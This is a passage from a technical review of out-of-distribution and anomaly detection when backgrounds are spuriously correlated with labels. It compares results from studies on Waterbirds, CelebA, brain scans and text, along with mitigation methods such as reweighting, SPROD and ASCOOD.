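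For example, the kernel density estimator detected defective wood with an AUROC of 94.7%, but the agreement was only about 32%. The wood grain contributed far more to the score than the small holes that were the actual defect. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute this to high-dimensional geometry, in which all the training images are nearly the same distance from a new one. The score then approximates the squared distance to the average training image, and ordinary grain differs from that average over a large area.

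The autoencoder reconstructed a large contamination in the middle of a bottle more accurately than some normal details near the edge, so these details dominated the error. Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that the effect comes mainly from the structure of the detectors, whereas in classifiers it usually comes from spurious correlations in the data. Averaging the three detectors' standardised scores reduced the effect, although the deep one-class model alone had a higher AUROC than the average.

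A detector that relies on the wrong pixels can make errors when the images change. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues showed this in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), using a detector that measures the distance in pixel values between an image and the nearest training images. They chose five types of product on which it worked well, then replaced the software that shrinks the photographs with a better version that smooths the result. The share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%.

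The detector had relied partly on fine noise across the whole picture. Smoothing removed this noise and lowered every image's anomaly score, so many defective products fell below the old threshold. Blurring the images before scoring them largely solved the problem. After the software change, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.93 with the blur and 0.80 without it.

Features learned without labels can have similar flaws. Kauffmann and colleagues examined two networks, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, that learn by matching different crops of the same photograph. Given photographs of fish, both responded to the people in them and hardly at all to the fish. A nearest-neighbour detector using these features might therefore accept a photograph of an angler holding an unfamiliar object.

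### Brain scans from another scanner

A change in the background can also raise the loss and cause false alarms. In *The OOD Blind Spot of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Heer, Postels and colleagues (2021) trained a VAE on brain scans of 653 healthy people. The model should reconstruct healthy tissue well and lesions badly, so a high reconstruction error should indicate a lesion. The "blind spot" is that the error alone is not enough to tell whether a lesion or a different scanner caused it.

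The test scans came from a collection recorded with other scanners and settings. Even its slices without lesions had higher errors than the original healthy scans, with an AUROC of 84%. These slices came from patients with brain tumours, so disease elsewhere in the brain may explain some of the difference. The AUROC was 72% for separating slices with lesions from healthy slices of both collections, and 83% for artificial lesions added to scans from the original collection.

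Heer and colleagues tried several ways to separate the two causes. Matching the brightness distributions of the scans raised the 72% only to 74%. They expected a lesion to concentrate the error in a small area and a new scanner to spread it over the whole brain, but a score that measures this spread reached only 65%. A score based on the likelihoods of several models detected the new collection with an AUROC of 91% but lesions with only 62%. They suggest using it as a first filter, then using a second score to detect lesions.

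The KL term of the VAE's loss was unreliable even for obviously foreign images. Its AUROC for detecting MNIST digits was 0%, because the digits scored as more normal than the brain scans.

### Likelihood and confidence on text

A loss that covers the entire input causes both false alarms and missed objects. Whether this is a disadvantage depends on the kind of change a detector should find. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) shows this for text. It compares a classifier's maximum softmax probability (MSP) with a likelihood score, the perplexity of the input text under a language model. Both models were about the same size, and neither was trained on unfamiliar texts.

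They distinguish new classes from "background shifts", a form of covariate shift in which the topic or style changes. The table gives some of their AUROCs in per cent.

| Familiar / unfamiliar texts | Change | Perplexity | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| News on five topics / other topics | New classes | 60.2 | 78.9 |
| Encyclopedia entries of four types / other types | New classes | 75.4 | 88.8 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) / business reviews (Yelp) | Background | 98.7 | 57.5 |
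| Sentence pairs (SNLI) / pairs from other genres (MNLI) | Background | 96.7 | 75.6 |

The MSP was better on both tests with new classes, and perplexity was better on 11 of the 12 background shifts. In the third row, the classifier was as accurate on business reviews as on film reviews, so its high confidence was justified. By Ahmed and Courville's standard, a detector should not flag these reviews.

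Arora and colleagues explain the difference with Bayes' rule. If the background is independent of the label, it cancels out of the class probabilities:

p(y | x) ∝ p(x_S | y) · p(y)

where x_S is again the semantic part. The density p(x) still contains the background. This argument assumes that the background does not predict the label, which is false for Waterbirds. There the factor p(x_B | y) remains in the class probabilities, so the advice to use confidence for new classes may not apply.

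Their results on texts designed to expose spurious cues support this caution. The MSP failed completely when such a cue made the classifier overconfident. Perplexity did slightly better, but repeated words could raise a text's probability and make it look familiar.

### Novelty detection under style changes

Methods for novelty detection learn from familiar images alone, without class labels. Any property that all these images share, such as the lighting, can then become part of what counts as normal. Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025), in *A Contrastive Teacher-Student Framework for Novelty Detection under Style Shifts*, try to prevent this by creating artificial anomalies that keep the style of the training images but change the main object:

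1. Use a pretrained network to compute a map of the pixels that matter most to its output, once for the original image and once for a slightly altered copy. Multiply the two maps, so that only regions important in both remain.
2. Select an important region covering 20% to 50% of the image and distort it heavily. Leave the rest unchanged.
3. Apply mild changes, such as different colours, to both the original and the distorted images.
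4. Train a "teacher", a pretrained network with one new layer, to tell the two sets apart.
5. Train a "student" network from scratch to match the teacher's output on familiar images and to differ from it on distorted ones.

The anomaly score is the difference between the outputs of the teacher and the student. Mirzaei and colleagues trained the method on street scenes from Cityscapes, a set of photographs from German cities. Its AUROC for detecting anomalies was 92.9% on new Cityscapes images and 84.2% on scenes from the video game GTA5. The eight other methods scored between 55.6% and 70.5% on GTA5. One of them almost matched the new method on Cityscapes, with 92.0%, but scored only 59.7% on GTA5.

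The method still lost 8.7 points when the style changed. It also depends on the pretrained network to find the object. If that network relied on water to recognise waterbirds, step 2 could distort the water and leave the bird intact. The teacher would then learn to treat an unfamiliar background as the anomaly.

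## Methods that reduce the effect of the background

A classifier that relies on water in the background to recognize gulls may still have learned what a gull looks like. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by freezing the features of an ordinarily trained network and fitting a new last layer to a small set of images in which the background did not predict the class. The resulting classifier matched or beat the worst-group accuracy of more elaborate methods. The features therefore already contained the information about the birds, but the original last layer gave too much weight to the background.

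The same change might help detection, since the boat in the toy model stood out more when the classifier relied on the object instead of the background. But Kirichenko and colleagues measured accuracy on known objects. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* cites their method without testing it as a detector, and *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* does not include it among the 30 or so methods it compares. These studies do not show whether retraining the last layer would also help detect more unknown objects. Retraining it could not improve a Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour score computed in the layer before it, because those scores do not use the last layer's weights.

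### Reweighting the training images

Zhang and Ranganath change the training of the whole network. They multiply each image's loss by a weight

w = p(y) / p(y | z)

where y is the class and z the background, so an image counts for more if its class is rare on that background. With equally frequent classes and r = 0.9, an ordinary image gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and a contradicting image gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. Each type then has half of the total weight, as it would at r = 0.5.

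With these weights, relying on the background alone no longer lowers the loss. At r = 0.9, a network with a margin of +3 on water and −3 on land has an average loss of 0.35 without the weights and 1.55 with them, which is higher than the 0.69 that equal logits give.

The standard Waterbirds training set needs more extreme weights, because its classes differ in size and its correlation is stronger:

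| Group | Images | Weight | Images × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.78 | 2,729 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 5.18 | 953 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 14.73 | 825 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.27 | 288 |

Reweighting makes the 56 waterbirds on land count as much as 825 images, but it adds no new images. Once a large network has memorised the 56, multiplying their loss by 14.73 has little effect, so it is important to choose when to stop training. Zhang and Ranganath keep the network from the epoch with the lowest reweighted validation loss, and that loss depends on a few validation images from the rare groups.

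For shared-background inputs on Waterbirds at r = 0.7, reweighting raised the AUROC of the energy score from 82.1% to 86.9%. With four runs with reweighting and four without, this difference is about twice its standard error. Reweighting also improved output-based detection on three other versions of the dataset, generated with different random seeds. The MSP, ODIN and the maximum logit also improved on CelebA and the coloured digits, but the energy score did not improve on the digits.

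Detection of fully new inputs improved mainly where the ordinary classifier had done badly. On Waterbirds, the AUROC of the MSP stayed at 97% at r = 0.7 but rose from 91.5% to 96.3% at r = 0.9. On the digits, it rose from 73.6% to 96.4% at r = 0.7, and on CelebA it hardly changed.

Reweighting also made the classifier less dependent on the cue. At r = 0.9, accuracy on the balanced Waterbirds test set rose from 89.4% to 90.9%. On the digits, it rose from 48.9% to 75.9%, close to the maximum possible from digit shape alone, because shape matches the label in only 75% of the images.

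Zhang and Ranganath take the method's theoretical guarantee from *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*. If the background is visible in the image, the ideal reweighted classifier does at least as well as guessing from the class frequencies, no matter how the relation between background and class changes. This guarantee applies only to known birds, not to boats.

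For unknown objects, reweighting can at best imitate a training set with r = 0.5. Ming and colleagues trained networks on such a set, and their detector still accepted 60% of the empty land and water scenes. Even with perfect reweighting, a detector would probably still accept many of these scenes.

Undersampling, a simpler alternative, discards images until the groups are equally large. Zhang and Ranganath found that it detected shared-background inputs about as well with output-based scores, but did worse with feature-based scores and lowered accuracy. On the standard Waterbirds set, undersampling would leave 224 of the 4,795 images.

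### When nobody has labelled the backgrounds

The weights require p(y | z), which is easy to count if someone has recorded whether each image shows water or land. Without such labels, Zhang and Ranganath use the outer border of the picture as a stand-in for the background:

1. Mask the centre of every training image, where the object usually is.
2. Train a separate classifier to predict the class from the border that remains.
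3. Use its probability for the image's true class as p(y | z), and compute the weights as before.

On Waterbirds, detection and balanced accuracy were comparable to those with the true background labels. This is encouraging, but water and forest are easy to recognise from a border, and the mask might hide a cue next to the object, such as the angler holding a tench. If a wing reaches the edge of the picture, the border also contains part of the bird.

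The border classifier has to be well calibrated, because small errors in low probabilities cause large errors in the weights. With equally frequent classes, an image's weight is 25 if the classifier gives its true class a probability of 2%, and 50 if the probability is 1%.

Editing the images can also break the correlation between background and label. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes BackMix, which uses the network's activations to estimate where the object is, then replaces background patches with patches from other images and keeps the label. This needs no background labels, but it fails if the activations highlight the background, such as water, instead of the object.

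### Removing the background from the features

Reweighting changes how the network uses the background, but hardly changes how much of it the features contain. At r = 0.9, the AUROC of a separate model that predicts the background from the features fell only from 93.5% to 92.7%. To help feature-based scores, Zhang and Ranganath add a penalty to the reweighted loss:

total loss = reweighted cross-entropy + λ · I(z; h, y)

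Here h is the feature vector, and I is the mutual information between the background z and the pair of features and label. It measures how much better someone could guess the background after seeing the pair:

I(z; h, y) = E[log p(z | h, y) / p(z)]

If the features and label are useless for guessing the background, the ratio is 1 and the penalty is zero. If they always reveal it, and water and land are equally frequent, the penalty is log 2, or 0.69. Training alternates between two models:

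1. A "critic" learns to predict the background from the features and the label.
2. The classifier takes one gradient step to reduce its reweighted loss and the critic's success together.
3. The critic trains for another two passes through the data, and the cycle repeats.

Both the expectation and the critic's training use the reweighted data. In the original data, nearly everything that distinguishes a waterbird also predicts water, so a network would have to discard nearly all the information that identifies the birds to make its features independent of the background.

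Including the label y in the penalty rules out features that carry no information about the background on their own but do when combined with the label. Suppose each familiar input consists of an object value s and a background value z, both uniform between 0 and 1. Unfamiliar inputs have the same backgrounds but object values between −1 and 0. Let the network's only feature be s + z, minus 1 whenever the sum exceeds 1. For familiar inputs, this feature is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the background is, so it carries no information about z on its own. But half of the unfamiliar inputs also land between 0 and 1, so no detector using this feature can separate them perfectly from familiar inputs. Anyone who knows s can recover z from the feature, so the penalty that includes y rules it out. The feature s alone would satisfy this penalty and separate the two kinds of input completely.

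The penalty lowered the AUROC for predicting the background from 93.5% to 74.5%, so the features still contained a good deal of background information. It significantly improved detection of shared-background inputs with the Mahalanobis distance on Waterbirds and on CelebA at r = 0.7. At r = 0.9, the CelebA results varied too much between runs to show an effect.

Detection did not improve on the digits, where shape only partly predicts the label. Each class therefore contains both zeros and ones, which form two clusters once the colour is removed. The Mahalanobis distance treats each class as a single cluster, so the class centre falls in the empty space between the two.

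For fully new inputs, the effect depends strongly on the score. On Waterbirds at r = 0.9, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose from 99.0% to 100%, while the MSP's fell from 91.5% to 69.8%. Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend the penalty only with feature-based scores, and reweighting alone with output-based ones. The penalty can also reduce accuracy, which fell from 93.1% to 88.8% at r = 0.7, and it takes a lot of computation because the critic is retrained after every step.

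### Why domain generalisation did not help

Ming and colleagues had already tried to reduce the effect of the background with five methods from domain generalisation, which trains a model on several environments so that it will work in a new one. On Waterbirds at r = 0.7, the energy score's AUROC for shared-background inputs was between 81.1% and 82.9% with these methods, compared with 81.0% for ordinary training. The standard errors were 2 to 3 points, so none of the methods clearly helped.

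Zhang and Ranganath attribute the problem to how the environments were defined in the experiment, with all the water images in one environment and all the land images in another. The two environments therefore have no backgrounds in common, and predicting well in one doesn't restrict how the model predicts in the other.

Two of the methods favour predictions that are stable across environments. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) favours features for which the same last layer is optimal in every environment, and risk extrapolation (REx) penalises differences in average loss between environments. A rule can meet both criteria while ignoring the bird completely. One such rule is 90% sure of "waterbird" on any water and 90% sure of "landbird" on any land. With equally frequent classes and r = 0.9, its average loss is 0.325 in both environments, and making it more or less confident would not lower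 the loss in either.

Domain-adversarial training (DANN) trains the network to produce features that look the same in both environments. Since most birds on water are waterbirds, this can remove the difference between the birds along with the difference between the backgrounds. The conditional version (CDANN) compares only images of the same class. Zhang and Ranganath show that CDANN's constraint implies the joint independence that their own penalty enforces, and that for some changes in the correlation the constraint yields a worse classifier than reweighting alone. This is consistent with the drop in the MSP's performance under their penalty, although they attribute the drop to difficulties in optimisation.

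The fifth method, group distributionally robust optimisation (GDRO), minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss. If the groups are defined by background alone, GDRO prepares the network for a change in the proportion of water and land backgrounds, but water still predicts waterbirds whatever the proportion. Sagawa and colleagues had defined the groups by bird and background together, which makes the background an unreliable predictor. Even then, once the highest group loss stops falling, reducing the losses of the other groups does not improve the GDRO objective. Predictions for those groups may stay less confident than they could be, which makes ordinary birds harder to tell from unknown objects.

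These explanations are plausible, but Zhang and Ranganath quote the results from Ming and colleagues and do not report new runs with better environments. Such runs would show whether the definition of the environments was the cause.

### Several prototypes per class

*Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* leaves the network as it is and changes the score. Its method, SPROD, represents each class by one or more prototypes, which are average feature vectors, and uses the distance to the nearest prototype as the anomaly score. It finds the prototypes in three stages:

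1. Rescale every training image's feature vector to length 1 and average the vectors of each class.
2. Assign each training image to the class with the nearest average. Within each true class, separate the correctly assigned images from the misassigned ones, and split the latter by the class they were mistaken for. Average each of these groups.
3. Move every image to the nearest group average within its own class, then recompute the averages.

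The idea is the same as in *Just Train Twice*. If an image of a gull in a forest lies closer to the average landbird than to the average waterbird, the forest is probably the reason, so the misassigned gulls can be used to identify a minority group without background labels. Stage 2 assigns some minority images correctly, and without stage 3 these would stay in the majority group.

In a version of the toy model without the rescaling, the features are the object value and three times the background value. With 95% of the waterbirds on water, their average is (1, 2.7), and the landbirds' average is (−1, −2.7). After refinement, each class has one prototype per background.

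| Image | Features | Distance after stage 1 | Distance after stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gull over the ocean | (1, 3) | 0.30 | 0 |
| Gull in a forest | (1, −3) | 2.02 | 0 |
| Boat on the ocean | (0, 3) | 1.04 | 1.00 |

Before the refinement, the gull in the forest looks more anomalous than the boat. The refinement makes the known birds look familiar on either background but hardly changes the boat's score, so a threshold can separate the birds from the boat.

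The test used a ResNet-50 with frozen, pretrained features and five datasets. Waterbirds (empty scenes) and CelebA (bald men) have their usual shared-background inputs. In UrbanCars, the background and an object beside the car both predict whether the car is urban or country, and the OOD images show both without a car. Animals MetaCoCo holds out two kinds of animal that share their backgrounds with the known kinds. Spurious ImageNet contains photographs of cues alone, such as a bird feeder that classifiers mistake for a hummingbird.

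The table gives the FPR95 for shared-cue inputs, followed by the AUROC.

| Dataset | MSP | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest neighbours | SPROD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 87.9 / 62.3 | 49.2 / 90.2 | 4.8 / 98.6 | 4.7 / 98.8 |
| CelebA | 98.7 / 46.0 | 96.0 / 57.8 | 94.4 / 54.5 | 93.7 / 61.6 |
| UrbanCars | 97.3 / 38.5 | 39.0 / 91.8 | 42.5 / 91.1 | 19.0 / 97.4 |
| Animals MetaCoCo | 83.8 / 79.7 | 93.0 / 62.9 | 79.9 / 79.7 | 70.1 / 82.1 |
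| Spurious ImageNet | 74.1 / 83.1 | 90.5 / 58.4 | 70.4 / 77.4 | 58.0 / 85.3 |
| Average | 88.4 / 61.9 | 73.5 / 72.2 | 58.4 / 80.3 | 49.1 / 85.0 |

SPROD had the highest AUROC on every dataset, including against eight other scores not shown in the table. Its advantage over the nearest-neighbour score is negligible on Waterbirds, but with the smaller ResNet-18 SPROD is clearly better there, with an AUROC of 98.3% compared with 93.9%. Measured by FPR95, the advantage is largest on UrbanCars, which has two cues and a correlation of 95%.

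The problem is still far from solved, given the average of 49.1%. Of the five datasets, Animals MetaCoCo is the closest to the example of the boat at sea, because it shows whole unfamiliar animals in familiar surroundings. SPROD accepted 70% of these animals. Some of them resemble the known ones, so the background is not the only difficulty. On CelebA, every method accepted more than 90% of the bald men.

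Fully new inputs were easier to detect. On average across one set of house-number images and two sets of scenes, SPROD and the nearest-neighbour score separated the new inputs perfectly from Waterbirds images, while the MSP had an AUROC of 86.2%.

The refinement helps mainly when the correlation is strong. With one prototype per class, detection was already competitive on Waterbirds at r = 0.5. At r = 0.9, performance fell at all three stages, but it fell least with the full method. Choosing the same number of prototypes by ordinary clustering gave slightly worse results on the datasets with strong correlations.

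Another comparison kept the refined prototypes but applied a softmax to the distances, which turns them into class probabilities. Detection became much worse, especially on datasets with two classes. This suggests that an output-based score can remain poor even when the features and prototypes are good, which is a reason for caution about retraining the last layer.

SPROD needs training images with class labels, and features that represent the objects well. It also assumes that an image is assigned to the wrong class because it shares a cue with that class. Most images in Spurious ImageNet do not fit this assumption because their cue belongs to a single class, but SPROD still did reasonably well on them. A group can also consist of a few odd or mislabelled images, and an unknown object that resembles them would then lie close to a prototype.

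### Synthetic and real outliers

A classifier can also learn to be unsure about a familiar background without a known object, if its training includes such images. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* makes them from the training images themselves. For each image, the method, called ASCOOD, does the following:

1. Compute the gradient of the true class's logit with respect to the pixel values, using the network in its current state.
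2. Keep only the largest gradient values (the top 10% on Waterbirds) and set the others to zero.
3. Multiply the result by a large number and add it to the image, so that the most important pixels become unrecognisable.
4. Train the network to classify the original image correctly and to give equal probabilities to all classes for the altered one.

The second part of the training loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted probabilities and a uniform distribution, which equals log K minus the entropy of the prediction for K classes. With two classes, it is zero for equal probabilities and 0.60 for a prediction of 98% to 2%. The method also standardises each feature vector to a fixed spread, which limits the vector's length and makes extreme confidence harder to reach.

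In the toy model, a successful outlier has an object value of 0 and a background value of 1. The network can give this image equal probabilities only if the background's weight b is 0, so it has to stop using the background, without anyone having to identify the background.

The method adds the gradient instead of subtracting it because addition raises the true class's logit while destroying the object. This produces an outlier that the network would otherwise accept with confidence. Subtraction produces outliers that already receive low confidence, so training on them helps less. In a test with unfamiliar car models, the FPR95 was 40.8% with addition, 60.2% with subtraction and 63.8% when the important pixels were only shuffled.

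The Waterbirds experiments used a ResNet-18 and a correlation of about 0.9. After training with ASCOOD, the FPR95 for shared-background inputs was 11.4%, compared with 60.4% for the MSP of an ordinary network and 31.7% for the best competing method. Average accuracy hardly changed (93.6% versus 93.7%). *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection* (Regmi, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, also gives results for five conventional OOD sets, where the FPR95 fell from 50.9% to 10.0%. The shared-background inputs were thus almost as easy to detect as the conventional ones. However, one of the five sets consists of scenes, so some of its backgrounds may be familiar.

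ASCOOD uses the ODIN score on these datasets, so an ordinary network scored with ODIN is a better baseline than one scored with the MSP. With ODIN, the ordinary network's AUROC for shared-background inputs was 84.9%, compared with 97.5% for ASCOOD, so most of the improvement over the MSP's 77.2% comes from the training. The training needs no outside data, but Regmi tuned the ODIN score's settings on separate OOD images.

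On CelebA, with grey hair as the class, the FPR95 for bald men fell from 56.0% to 42.6%. The outliers here came from adding random noise, instead of gradients, to the images, so this result is not evidence for the gradient method.

A more fundamental weakness is that the method uses the network's own gradients to identify which pixels belong to the object. If the network relies on water, the largest gradients may well lie on the water. The method would then alter the water and leave the gull intact, and training the network to be unsure about the resulting image would teach it to ignore the gull. The published examples do show altered birds, but they come from a late stage of training. The good results on Waterbirds suggest that this problem did not dominate there, but it could with a stronger correlation between bird and background, or with a network that had not already learned to recognise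 objects.

Outlier exposure avoids this circularity by using real images of things outside the classifier's classes. The classifier is again trained to give every class equal probability on these images. The Waterbirds and CelebA experiments in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* used photographs of cars. A variant called MixOE blends the outlier images with the training images.

| Training | Waterbirds, FPR95 / AUROC | CelebA, FPR95 / AUROC |
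|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with MSP | 60.4 / 77.2 | 56.0 / 82.5 |
| Outlier exposure | 33.3 / 92.6 | 100.0 / 70.2 |
| MixOE | 42.1 / 88.1 | 77.5 / 74.3 |
| ASCOOD | 11.4 / 97.5 | 42.6 / 86.5 |

Training with photographs of cars as outliers improved detection on Waterbirds but worsened it on CelebA. A network can learn to make low-confidence predictions on cars without learning to do so on bald heads, because cars look so different from faces. Photographs of boats on lakes would be better outliers for a bird classifier than photographs of cars in streets. But collecting them requires some idea of what the classifier will encounter, and someone has to check that they contain no birds.

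### What each method needs

The last two columns give the AUROC in per cent before and after each change, on Waterbirds unless stated otherwise. Both values in a row come from the same study. For SPROD, ASCOOD and outlier exposure, the "before" value is for the MSP of an ordinary network. The studies used different networks, correlation strengths and OOD images, so comparing rows does not show which method is best.

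| Method | Knowledge required | Retraining | Shared-background inputs | Fully new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New last layer | A small image set in which the background does not predict the class | Last layer | Not measured | Not measured |
| Reweighting | Background labels, or a border that reveals the background | Whole network | 82.1 → 86.9 (energy, r = 0.7) | 91.5 → 96.3 (MSP, r = 0.9) |
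| Reweighting and joint independence | The same | Whole network and a critic | Improved (Mahalanobis distance) | 99.0 → 100 (Mahalanobis distance, r = 0.9) |
| SPROD | Class labels | None | 62.3 → 98.8 | 86.2 → 100 |
| ASCOOD | Class labels, and some OOD images for tuning | Whole network | 77.2 → 97.5 | 79.8 → 98.0 |
| Outlier exposure | Real outliers that resemble the expected ones | Whole network | 77.2 → 92.6 | 91.1 → 92.8 (CIFAR-10) |
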